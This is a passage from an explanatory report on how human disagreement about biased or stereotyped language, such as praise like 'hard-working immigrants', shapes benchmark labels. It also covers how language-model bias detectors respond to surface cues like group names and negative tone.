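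### How little demographic groups predict

Recent studies suggest that a reader's age, gender or race is a poor guide to their verdict. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in verdicts on the same text, and in two of the datasets none explained more than 2.6%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

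Wang and colleagues divide each verdict into three parts:

verdict = average for the text + shift for the person's group + individual remainder

The remainder is usually much larger than the shift, but it shrinks when researchers average over many people. If the remainder has variance σ² for one person, its average over n people has variance σ²/n, while the group's shift stays the same size.

Suppose that 60% of immigrants and 50% of locals consider "hard-working immigrants" biased. With equal numbers of each, group membership explains only 1% of the variation in individual verdicts. Two people from the same group agree 51% of the time on average, and two from different groups agree 50% of the time. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would still detect the ten-point gap, since chance would rarely shift it by more than about four points. Immigrants can therefore be more likely than locals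 to consider the phrase biased, even though knowing which group someone belongs to barely helps predict their verdict.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar conclusion from four datasets of harmful language. Their models accounted for some annotators giving higher ratings in general and some texts receiving higher ratings. In two datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In a third, the researchers split the annotators into two demographically similar halves and found one characteristic that mattered in both, a moral concern to protect vulnerable people from harm. Demographic characteristics mattered more in combination. In one dataset, for example, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

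In the fourth dataset, the only consistent effects came from whether annotators were comfortable seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. This is weaker evidence that moral standards divide readers than the result about concern for the vulnerable. Wanting to remove a comment is almost the same judgement as calling it toxic, while the questionnaire about concern for the vulnerable didn't mention the texts. All these datasets cover offensive or hateful language, and standards for praise could divide readers differently.

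### The argument from disagreement

Findings like these might suggest that bias is in the eye of the beholder. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. Informed readers disagree about whether some phrases are biased.
2. If the bias were in the text, informed readers would agree about it.
3. So the bias of these phrases is in the reader.

The first premise is probably true, but most of the evidence so far comes from readers who may not have been well informed. Crowd workers who disagree about a post may have read it differently or missed a reference. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* comes closer to a proper test, because its 21 annotators judged reclaimed slurs aimed at their own communities. On a measure that works much like kappa, their agreement was very low, at 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. But they often couldn't tell who had written a post or why, and the researchers gave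 them no training.

A simpler reason to accept the premise for "hard-working immigrants" is that Migrants' Rights Network and a well-meaning politician could agree on every fact about the phrase and still disagree about whether respect should ever depend on work.

The second premise is much weaker, because people can disagree about something that doesn't depend on them. Two doctors can disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture. People can also agree that a room is at 19 degrees but disagree about whether it is warm, because they apply different thresholds to the same temperature. Ambiguity is another counterexample. It is a property of the sentence, but it may lead competent readers to different verdicts. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes the related point that annotators can differ simply because two or more views are plausible.

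One could defend the premise by saying that readers who miss a bias aren't informed. That may be true of a man who sees nothing racist in a post because he shares its opinion. But if "informed" just means "reaches the right verdict", the second premise is trivial and the first can't be true. A better test would ignore readers' verdicts. It could check whether they can paraphrase the sentence accurately, know the stereotypes it might call to mind, and judge it the same way when another group replaces immigrants.

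Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because bias that isn't in the text could be in the writer's attitude or in the text's effects on the people it describes. If bias were only a reader's reaction, nobody could be wrong about it, not even a reader who took offence at "Immigrants are not lazy" after missing the "not".

A more careful version of the argument doesn't claim that informed readers must agree. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's ways of life than by better and worse perceptions of objective values. Similarly, one could argue that readers' beliefs and values best explain their verdicts on bias. The results of Sap and colleagues fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the possibility that some beliefs make people worse at noticing real racism. To choose between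 these explanations, researchers would need a way to establish whether a post is racist without relying on the raters. That requires a view about what makes a text biased.

### Four views of what fixes the verdict

People who call a phrase biased may be talking about its content, its effects or its writer's attitude. Some people think only one of these is really bias.

On the first view, a text is biased because of what it states or implies about a group. Verdicts are then relatively easy to check, since anyone can point to the words and argue about what follows from them. The view also explains how a reader can be wrong. Someone who thinks that "Immigrants are lazy" makes no claim about immigrants has misunderstood English. But content alone doesn't determine which claims are objectionable. Two readers can agree that "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants" makes hard work a condition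 for a visa, and disagree about whether that condition is biased or sensible.

Others locate bias in the writer's intent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, for example, gave their participants a definition of hate speech covering language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group". This view suits decisions about blame, because it excuses a learner of English who uses an insulting word by mistake. But it also has the odd consequence that a sentence insulting a whole group would be unbiased if its writer had copied it without thinking.

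Attitudes are also hard to read. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels with the emotions that writers had expressed. Annotators from the writer's own group typically found 60% of these emotions, and other annotators found 56%. Only a little over half of the emotions that either group named were correct. Prejudice is probably harder to recognise than emotions, since people have more reason to hide it.

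An effects view judges language by what it does to the people it describes. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets, not what its writer meant. This view explains why a friendly compliment can be objectionable, as in the experiments where Asian Americans suspected that praise hid other beliefs about them. But a text can have bad effects without being biased. An accurate report that six immigrants injured their hands might lead an employer to stop hiring immigrants, but it would be strange to call the report biased for that reason. Effects also differ from reader to reader, so somebody has to decide whose reactions count and how to weigh them.

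On the last view, whether a phrase is biased depends on the standard used to judge it, such as accuracy, or respect that doesn't depend on usefulness. This differs from saying that bias is in the reader, because readers can misapply their own standards. If an editor's rule is that crime stories shouldn't mention origin, she is wrong by that rule when she lets a story mention that a burglar is an immigrant.

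The view that a verdict of bias depends on the reader's standard does not imply that a racist's standard is as good as anyone else's. People can still argue that a standard is unjust or rests on a false belief, and such arguments sometimes succeed. A more serious objection is that people who argue about "hard-working immigrants" seem to contradict each other, yet a phrase can be biased by one person's standard and acceptable by another's without contradiction. The best reply is that they disagree about which standard everyone should use.

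The last view seems the most convincing, and it can include much of the others, since a standard can be about content, attitudes or effects. Once readers agree on what they are judging and by what standard, some verdicts are mistaken. For example, it is wrong to say that the sentence "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter" states that all immigrants work hard. If readers differ only in their standards, learning more about the phrase won't show which of them is right, and they have to argue about ethics or the purpose of the judgement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates annotation disagreement that researchers should resolve from disagreement they should preserve, and a dispute about a phrase can contain both kinds.

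### Whether the people described should have more say

Suvarna and colleagues argue that the judgements of members of the targeted group should be the gold standard for toxicity. They collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

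Some of the 27.5% disagreement is to be expected, because any two panels of three people will sometimes disagree. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group, on the same measure that *IYKYK* used. If they agreed about as well on yes-or-no labels, two panels chosen at random would disagree on 18–26% of posts. This rough estimate suggests that most of the disagreement would remain if membership made no difference. But members' and outsiders' ratings differed significantly overall, so membership has some effect, as we would expect from the work on group averages.

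One argument for giving members of the group more say is that they have better evidence. They are more likely to have heard a phrase used against them and to know what tends to follow, and they know how it feels to hear it. The strength of this argument depends on the question being asked. Members' reports are among the best evidence available about a phrase's effects on the group. Members have a smaller advantage in judging the writer's attitude, and establishing a pattern across a newspaper's archive requires counting examples.

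*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* provides the main argument on the other side. Its annotators agreed so little that belonging to the targeted community couldn't determine a single correct answer. The researchers recruited them through networks for people who work on AI, so they may not have been typical, but a more varied sample would be unlikely to agree more. Members may still know more on average, but with so little agreement, asking one member is a poor substitute for asking many.

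A different argument, based on fairness, is that people who have to live with the consequences of a decision should have a say in it, even if they are no better than anyone else at detecting bias. This seems right when choosing a standard, which is partly a decision about how a society should treat them. It is less persuasive when deciding what a sentence means or whether a statistic is accurate. A writer accused of prejudice also has something at stake, and is entitled to an answer based on what the text says.

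It is also hard to decide which immigrants to ask. A surgeon with a work visa, a refugee waiting for a decision and a cannery worker may have little in common beyond having moved, and their interests can conflict. A policy that rewards hard work might help the surgeon but hurt the refugee. A panel recruited through employers would also leave out people like the man with the bad back, who have the most direct reason to object to the phrase.

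## How disagreement becomes a benchmark label

Most benchmarks, the labelled test sets that researchers use to compare systems, allow only one label per item. If readers from different backgrounds disagree about whether "hard-working immigrants" is biased, the researchers have to pick one answer or leave the phrase out. Their choice can raise or lower a system's score even though the system hasn't changed.

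### One sentence under six rules

In an invented example, three annotators read "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants" without knowing who wrote it, and must label it "biased" or "not biased". Ana thinks the sentence is about immigrants in general and votes "biased". Ben thinks it is about only the immigrants who work hard and votes "not biased". Carla can't tell, but the form has no option for that, so she guesses "biased".

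| Rule | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Biased" |
| Unanimity | Nothing, because the researchers drop the sentence |
| Expert adjudication | The label that best fits the expert's definition |
| "Needs context" as a third option | One vote for each option |
| Continuous score | 45 out of 100, the average of ratings of 80, 5 and 50 |
| Soft label | 0.73 for "biased", 0.27 for "not biased" |

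Under majority vote, Carla's guess settles the label, and nobody who downloads the dataset can see that it was a guess. An expert with a written definition should be more consistent than three volunteers, but an expert looking for generalisations about immigrants would face the same problem as Carla, because the sentence doesn't make clear whether it generalises about them.

A "needs context" option lets Carla give her real answer, but the researchers still need a rule for breaking the resulting three-way tie. The continuous score can hide disagreement, since three annotators who each gave a rating of 45 would produce the same average as Ana, Ben and Carla, even though Ana and Ben disagree.

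A soft label records how the votes split. The simplest version is the share of votes, here 0.67 for "biased". Another common version uses the softmax function:

soft label for "biased" = eᵇ / (eᵇ + eⁿ)

Here b is the number of votes for "biased", n is the number for "not biased", and e is about 2.718. Two votes for "biased" and one for "not biased" give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

| Votes for "biased" out of three | Share of votes | Softmax |
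|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Softmax never reaches 0 or 1, which is sensible when only three people have voted, since a fourth might disagree. But the result depends only on the difference between the two counts. If 100 annotators split 52 to 48 in favor of "biased", softmax gives that label 0.98 because it has four more votes. With that many annotators, the plain share, 0.52, is a much better record of the split.

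### How the rule changes a detector's score

Suppose the same annotators judge five more sentences, and an expert labels a sentence "biased" only if it generalises about immigrants. Two detectors estimate the probability that each sentence is biased. The insult detector gives a high probability only to open insults. The keyword detector also gives 0.60 to any sentence that mentions both immigrants and hard work. These numbers are invented too.

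| Sentence | Votes for "biased" | Soft label | Expert's label | Insult detector | Keyword detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are lazy." | 3 | 0.95 | Biased | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants." | 2 | 0.73 | Not biased | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants." | 2 | 0.73 | Needs context | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "Immigrants work hard." | 1 | 0.27 | Biased | 0.05 | 0.60 |
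| "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter." | 1 | 0.27 | Not biased | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "The cannery hired 40 immigrants in November." | 0 | 0.05 | Not biased | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "biased", the detectors score as follows:

| Rule | Insult detector | Keyword detector |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 6 correct | 4 of 6 correct |
| Unanimity | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |
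| Expert's labels | 4 of 6 correct | 3 of 6 correct |
| Soft label (average error, lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The detectors give opposite labels to all four sentences about hard work, but they tie under majority vote because each gets two of the four right. The unanimity rule removes those four sentences from the test, so both detectors get perfect scores. The insult detector scores higher when the expert's labels are used.

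Soft labels favour the keyword detector, mainly because its score of 0.60 is never very far from the label produced by a split vote. This doesn't mean it detects bias better. It gives the cannery report and the demand about visas the same score, though no sensible editor would consider them equally suspect.

### How two real datasets label praise

StereoSet, a widely used benchmark of stereotypes in language models, contains a sentence much like the running example. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021) built it by asking American crowd workers to write a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and a meaningless sentence about each of many groups. Five other workers classified the sentences in each set, and the researchers kept the set if at least three agreed on the labels. About 83% of the sets passed.

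One set begins, "We'll likely fly over Cape Verde on our flight tomorrow." In one possible next sentence, the speaker calls the people there "very hard-working, despite living on an island chain". In another, the speaker bets that they are "pretty lazy". All five workers labelled the "hard-working" sentence an anti-stereotype and the "lazy" one a stereotype.

The vote was unanimous, so this label would pass any agreement filter. But both sentences generalise about the people of Cape Verde, and the five American crowd workers probably had no firm expectations of them. The same five people labelled the whole set, so they may have decided that "lazy" was the stereotype and "hard-working" must be its opposite. In a set about Hispanic people, four of five workers likewise chose "anti-stereotype" for "They are all hard working and many enter America legally."

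Nadeem and colleagues want a language model to prefer neither the stereotypes nor the anti-stereotypes in StereoSet, because either kind of overgeneralisation can hurt the group it describes. They also tried asking writers for neutral sentences, but dropped the category because the writers struggled to stay neutral and several validators often classified the results as stereotypes or anti-stereotypes. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed the sentences readers were most likely to disagree about.

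StereoDetect, the dataset of 9,112 sentences described earlier, does have neutral labels. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tell annotators not to label a sentence neutral if it makes a generalisation of either kind. One of their examples is "People from Y community are always hardworking", which they call a positive stereotype. By that rule, the sentence about Cape Verde can't be neutral.

The label changes again if the group's name is missing. In a prompt for testing language models, Shejole and Bhattacharyya give "They are very hard working" as an example of "bias" because it describes some people without naming a social group. They also labeled StereoSet's stereotypes and anti-stereotypes about certain groups, including Cape Verde, as "bias". So the sentence that StereoSet's workers unanimously called an anti-stereotype may have become "bias" in StereoDetect, even though no reader had changed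 their mind.

StereoDetect also combines several aggregation rules:

- Neutral sentences about a group needed the agreement of all three annotators.
- Anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people needed two of the three.
- The researchers themselves selected and rewrote the stereotypes and anti-stereotypes that came from StereoSet.

Annotators agreed very closely on the two groups of sentences they checked, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.87. The task was fairly easy, because few people would mistake the neutral facts, such as a country's currency or the origin of a group's name, for stereotypes.

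The sentence "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter" would be a harder test. Under the guidelines, it isn't a stereotype because it doesn't generalise, but it isn't neutral either because "hard-working" expresses a judgement.

The best detector that Shejole and Bhattacharyya trained had an overall F1 of 0.946. It scored 0.90 on both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, which implies an average of about 0.98 on the other three labels. Its scores were perfect on sentences about sexual orientation. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest this is because the stereotypes in this category are negative and the anti-stereotypes are affirming. A detector could therefore do well on them using tone alone, but this would fail on "Immigrants work hard", a stereotype with a friendly tone.

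### Agreement on a flawed test

Annotators can also agree on an item that doesn't measure what its designers intended. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks about gender and occupations. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, typically one about a disadvantaged group and one about an advantaged group, and tests which sentence a language model gives a higher probability.

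The salmon in the title comes from a StereoSet item filed under race. It begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and continues with an exchange student who stars either in art shows and drama performances or on the football team. It is hard to say what racial stereotype a preference for either version would indicate. A CrowS-Pairs item that compares a Scottish horse with an American one is similarly unclear.

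Four of the researchers checked samples of 100 tests from most of the benchmarks against a list of such pitfalls. The table shows the estimated share of sound pairs in the two stereotype benchmarks. The last column also includes pairs whose only problems are basic, such as typos or sentences of very different lengths.

| Benchmark | No pitfalls | At most basic problems |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
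| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

Even when basic slips are ignored, as in the last column, at least nine pairs in ten had a more serious problem. So although a pair can fail the checklist on one misplaced comma, that strictness explains little of the failure rate.

StereoSet's requirement that at least three of five validators agree on a label did not catch these problems. For example, four of the five called "Most people there are Muslim", said of Afghanistan, a stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues list it as a true statement that is neither a stereotype nor an anti-stereotype. The validators had to choose from the available categories, which did not include "true". Annotators can therefore agree on a label even when the categories do not suit the sentence.

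Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) designed *WarBias*, a Ukrainian and English benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country, to avoid these pitfalls. They started from a list of 120 stereotypes, including flattering ones, and used a language model to write sentences expressing and countering them. At least two annotators then reviewed each set of three sentences and either accepted it or flagged a problem.

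In the first round, two reviewers of the same set gave the same verdict 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, was only 0.03. Makovska and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the paradox described earlier, because 90.5% of verdicts were "accept", and note that AC1 was 0.80.

Reviewers hardly agreed about which sentences were flawed. About 9.5% of verdicts were flags, so two reviewers would give matching verdicts 83% of the time by chance alone. Judging by the published figures, when one reviewer flagged a set, another also flagged it only about one time in ten, which is close to the overall flag rate.

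Makovska and colleagues also note that the same annotators reached an alpha of 0.89 on multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. In a later round, annotators caught 80% of the errors the researchers had planted. These results suggest that the annotators were paying attention, but don't resolve their disagreement about real sentences, because planted errors are usually meant to be recognisable and the scenarios were written to have a correct answer.

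Makovska and colleagues sensibly treated each flag as a reason to look again rather than as a label, and they revised 284 sets in response. A single flag is enough to justify a second look, even if nobody else noticed the problem.

WarBias also includes a continuous score, for which annotators used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how serious the consequences would be if many people believed each stereotype. "All veterans are natural leaders of civilian teams" scored 34, while the claim that displaced people receive benefits they don't deserve scored 85. With a scale like this, a dataset can label a flattering generalisation as a stereotype without implying that it is as harmful as an insult. But each score averages only two ratings, so small differences between scores mean little.

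### What an agreement filter removes

Some researchers exclude contested cases. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six language models with Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. The posts came from searches that combined groups with traits, including "hardworking" for posts about race. Three native speakers each gave every post one of seven labels: "no stereotype", or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. Sun kept a post only if all three chose the same stereotype label.

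| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results | 55,619 |
| Duplicates removed | 48,332 |
| Language checked | 43,698 |
| Context checked | 26,020 |
| Unanimous stereotype label | 17,258 |
| Final selection | 12,000 |

Sun removed many difficult cases before the annotators voted, including ambiguous posts, quotations and replies that opposed a stereotype. The voting rule then removed another third of the posts. These included posts that all three annotators considered free of stereotypes as well as disputed ones, and the published totals don't separate the two.

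The vote removed 46% of the English candidates and 53% of the Spanish ones, but only 15% of the French and 13% of the German. The audit then compares models across these languages, so part of any difference between languages could come from how much disagreement the vote removed from each collection.

A filter like this can change the mix of stereotypes. Suppose that half the stereotypes in a collection are explicit and half are implicit, and that each annotator, judging independently, recognises an explicit one 95% of the time and an implicit one 50% of the time.

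- All three recognise an explicit stereotype 0.95³, or 86%, of the time.
- All three recognise an implicit stereotype 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time.

After filtering, about 13% of the stereotypes are implicit. A detector that catches every explicit stereotype and misses every implicit one would find about 87% of the stereotypes in the filtered test, but only 50% of those in the original collection.

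If the dataset also keeps sentences that all three annotators consider harmless, it would label another 12.5% of the implicit stereotypes in this example "not biased". A detector that correctly flagged these stereotypes would lose points.

The gap between 95% and 50% is assumed, but its direction is plausible, given how rarely the Spanish annotators agreed about which stereotypes were implicit. The effect would be smaller for hints that nearly everyone understands, such as "Of course she aced the math test", which might well pass a unanimity rule. The rule is most likely to remove sentences like "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants", where recognising a stereotype depends on which reading an annotator chooses.

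The audit's own result on praise illustrates the limit. Sun had each model choose ten times between the stereotyped version of a post and one with the groups swapped. The score is 0 if the model splits its choices evenly and 1 if it always makes the same choice, in either direction:

score = 2 × |number of stereotyped choices − 5| / 10

For English posts about gender, the six models averaged 0.200 on positive stereotypes and 0.293 on negative ones. Random choices would average about 0.246. Sun warns that a high score doesn't show which way a model leans. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that always picked the first option could score 0 if the researchers listed each version first equally often. Three people had also recognised each positive post as a favourable gender stereotype, so we can learn little from the lower score about praise that readers disagree on.

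### Whether a test needs agreed answers

Researchers who filter for agreement have a strong argument that a test without agreed answers measures nothing. If three careful readers can't agree whether a sentence is biased, there may be no correct answer. Scoring systems against a two-to-one vote would then reward whichever system happened to match the deciding reader's guess. Filtering also removes labeling mistakes and badly written items, which can split readers in the same way as a serious dispute.

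There is good reason to leave contested sentences out of an accuracy score, but not to present that score as a measure of how well a system detects bias in general. A hearing test that used only loud tones would give very consistent results, but it would miss most people with mild hearing loss. Researchers could at least report how many sentences they removed and publish them separately, so that others can see how a system handles them.

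Another option is to add the information annotators lacked. The multiple-choice part of WarBias has 240 questions about scenarios such as two people returning rented flats, one of whom has been displaced by war. Some versions give the information needed to tell who damaged the furniture, and when a version leaves this out, the correct answer is "not enough information". Annotators chose the same answer 92.9% of the time, which suggests that people can agree when a text doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. Even so, most of their requests for changes concerned the versions with missing information, because they expected to work out the answer.

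A dataset could treat the running example in the same way, by including it once alone and twice with a following sentence:

- "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants. The rest should go home."
- "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants. I have never met one who wasn't."

The first addition makes the phrase restrictive, and the second turns it into praise for immigrants in general. Annotators would probably agree about what each version means, but they might still disagree about whether the praise is biased. A detector that explained both versions the same way would miss the difference in meaning.

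### Keeping every annotator's answer

Perspectivism is the view that a dataset should preserve annotators' separate judgements, because disagreement can contain information that a single label loses. EVALITA, an Italian campaign for evaluating language technology, takes this approach in a task on detecting gender stereotypes. The organisers give participants every annotator's judgement and score systems against a number that combines all of them, rather than a majority label.

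The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a series of competitions on disputed labels, tested systems in two ways in 2025. In one test, systems predicted how a group of annotators would split, and in the other they predicted each annotator's answer. It is harder to do well on the second test by giving a middling score like the keyword detector's 0.60, because a system has to identify who will object. The 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, so success on them wouldn't show that a system can predict disagreement about stereotypes.

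The most practical reason to keep the individual votes is that other researchers can then apply a different rule. StereoSet's published data include these votes as well as the final labels. A sentence about a musician who is "such a hard worker" that he has no time for music was labeled an anti-stereotype by three votes to two, while the label for Cape Verde was unanimous. The final labels alone don't show this difference. Nadeem and colleagues suggest that users who want cleaner data could require four votes.

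Keeping votes separate also preserves minority views. If one annotator in five is an immigrant who can't work, and only she objects to a phrase, a majority vote discards the objection of the person the phrase affects most. A soft label shows that one in five annotators objected, and a record of individual votes also shows who did.

Three votes give a poor estimate of what readers in general think. If exactly half the population considers a phrase biased, three randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and softmax will then give the phrase a label of 0.05 or 0.95. Five annotators will be unanimous about 6% of the time. A system that learns to reproduce soft labels from small panels is therefore partly learning who happened to be on each panel.

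Keeping every vote also keeps mistakes and prejudices. In the American study described earlier, people with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, and a soft label would count their answers like anyone else's. Majority vote has the same flaw, but a perspectivist dataset at least lets researchers find such annotators and see how the labels change without them, though researchers would still have to justify leaving them out.

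Many users need a decision, such as whether to remove a comment, and they can still get one from the share of annotators who flagged it. A moderator can set a threshold and act only on comments above it. The threshold can also depend on the consequences, with a lower one for showing a writer a gentle warning than for banning an account. Hard labels fix the threshold in advance, usually at half the votes, for users with very different purposes.

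The hardest weakness to fix is that a vote doesn't include a reason. Ana and Carla both voted "biased", but Ana had found a generalisation and Carla was guessing. Researchers could tell these votes apart by asking annotators to paraphrase the sentence before judging it. They could then ask everyone to judge both readings of "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants". If Ana and Ben gave the same verdicts, they had disagreed about what the sentence meant, and the dataset could include an agreed label for each reading. If they still differed, they disagreed about what counts as biased, and the dataset should record which standard each of them used.

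## What bias detectors respond to

A detector can match a benchmark's labels without responding to what the sentences convey. Biased sentences often share surface signs, such as the name of a group or a hostile tone, and a detector that picks up only those signs will be right whenever they accompany a biased claim. It makes mistakes when the signs and the claim appear without each other, as in "hard-working immigrants", where the claim is biased but the tone is kind.

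### Two detectors that never find the claim

Suppose the task is to flag sentences that convey a generalisation about immigrants, flattering or not. A word detector flags every sentence that contains "immigrants", while a tone detector flags every unfavourable sentence and no others.

| Sentence | Conveys a generalisation? | Word detector | Tone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are lazy." | Yes | Correct flag | Correct flag |
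| "Immigrants work hard." | Yes | Correct flag | Miss |
| "Some of us still get up in the morning." (in a speech about immigration) | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter." | No | False alarm | Correct pass |
| "The cannery hired 40 immigrants in November." | No | False alarm | Correct pass |
| "Six immigrants injured their hands on the gutting line." | No | False alarm | False alarm |

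The word detector is right about two of the six sentences and the tone detector about three. But both would get a perfect score on a test made up of open insults to immigrants and remarks about the weather. The word detector flags "Immigrants work hard" correctly, but for the same reason it flags the hiring notice, so one correct flag is weak evidence that a detector is responding to the claim.

Real models have made similar mistakes. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that favourable words such as "caring", "nurturing" and "strong" made GPT-3.5, now an old model, less likely to identify a sentence as the stereotype.

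### Noticing bias and pointing to it

A detector that has found what makes a text biased should be able to point to the passages responsible. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests this on 50 English news articles. It covers nine ways a passage can bias its reader, including stereotyping, repeating a claim until it seems true, dwelling on bad news, and using an expert's title in place of evidence. Two trained annotators marked the passages, and a third person reviewed their labels to produce an agreed version. They judged each passage by its likely effect on a reader, not by the writer's intent.

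Annotators agreed on whether an article contained a given type of bias with an average kappa of 0.53, and the kappa for stereotyping alone was also 0.53. Fettach and De Bie then tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5. The table gives the best score any model reached, in each case after it was shown ten annotated articles as examples.

| Task | Best model | One annotator against the other |
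|---|---|---|
| Which types of bias an article contains (F1) | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Share of articles with every type right | 13% | 36% |
| Where the biasing passages are (F1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The first row overstates the models' ability. Repetition occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, so a model can score well by reporting it in almost every article. Judging by the published counts, a program that gave every article the same four labels without reading it would score 0.59, while the models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 without examples.

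The models' mistakes suggest that the models were responding to easy cues. They over-reported three types of bias that each have such a cue: negative words, a cited authority or a mention of the past. Of the passages they marked for these types, 61% had not been marked for anything by any annotator. The table shows how often those passages contained the cue, compared with random stretches of the same length.

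| Type of bias | Articles in the agreed labels | Articles according to the models (mean) | Wrongly marked passages with the cue | Random text with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwelling on the negative | 23 | 39 | 59% | 20% |
| Authority in place of evidence | 19 | 30 | 59% | 26% |
| An idealised past | 6 | 10.5 | 35% | 11% |

In one article with no biasing passages, all six models marked a sentence that cited a public health agency for a fact. Under the annotators' codebook, quoting an expert is biasing only if the expert's title takes the place of evidence.

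Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues rather than to what makes a passage manipulative. The results support this for the three types in the table, but the instructions may be part of the problem. The models received a one-line definition of each type, while the annotators had the full codebook, with its exceptions and counterexamples. The researchers also didn't ask the models to reason before answering. A newer model, or the same models with the codebook, could do better.

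The models also located stereotyping poorly, with an average F1 of 0.18, though it wasn't among the types they over-reported. The codebook lists "Immigrants tend to…" as a signal of stereotyping but exempts properly hedged statistics. A detector that responded only to the signal would flag "Immigrants tend to work longer hours, on average, in this sample."

### Immigration words and a negative tone

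Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used models to label 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration, aiming to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. When the prompt asked for a single judgement, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile. The share fell to 21.8% when the prompt asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively.

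The difference was largest for comments about welfare and economic competition. GPT-5.2 found hostility in them 28.7 percentage points more often than people did when it made one judgement, but only 0.7 points more often when it answered two questions. Hakimi and colleagues think the single judgement let the model flag comments just for combining immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. The two questions made it check whether the negativity was aimed at immigrants.

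This did not work for comments about border control. Two models, each tested in two configurations, labeled these comments hostile 45 to 63 points more often than people did. The second question counts "deportation rhetoric" as a negative portrayal, and the models may have applied it more literally than the human annotators. The subject was too rare to affect the overall scores much, so someone who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

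In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had models judge the same texts separately for offensive wording and for hostile intent. In one collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of the comments with offensive wording but only 33% of those with hostile intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% and 25%. In another collection, however, GPT-5.2 found 90% of the cases of hostile intent. The answers counted as correct came from a formula applied to GPT-4.1's ratings, so some of the apparent misses may be GPT-4.1's mistakes.

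*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Omni-Moderation, a moderation model, often gave high harassment and hate scores to posts that people thought were probably reclaiming a slur. WildGuard, another moderation model, almost never identified a slur's use as reclaimed.

### Why omissions escape detection

Better attention to the wording would still leave a detector unable to find some biases. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model in three roles, which look for biased language, evidence and framing. If the three disagree, a formula weighs their arguments:

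weight = importance of the role × confidence × evidence factor

The evidence factor is 0 for a claim of bias that quotes nothing from the text, but 0.6 for a claim of neutrality that quotes nothing. Suppose the role that looks for biased language, which has an importance of 0.5, is 90% confident that a sentence leaves out something crucial. It has no words to quote, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0, or 0. Another role, with an importance of 0.25, is 50% confident that the sentence is neutral. Its weight is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.075, so the system labels the sentence neutral.

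The rule sensibly protects against unfounded accusations. The system correctly classified 84.7% of 4,121 news sentences that experts had labelled, missing 341 biased sentences and raising 288 false alarms. Many of the false alarms were factual reports of partisan events, or reports of crimes and disasters whose emotional words came from the subject matter. The tone detector makes the same mistake with the injured hands.

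Joshi and colleagues sorted 100 of the missed sentences by hand. They attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. If this sample is typical, omission accounts for nearly half of the misses and about a quarter of all the system's errors.

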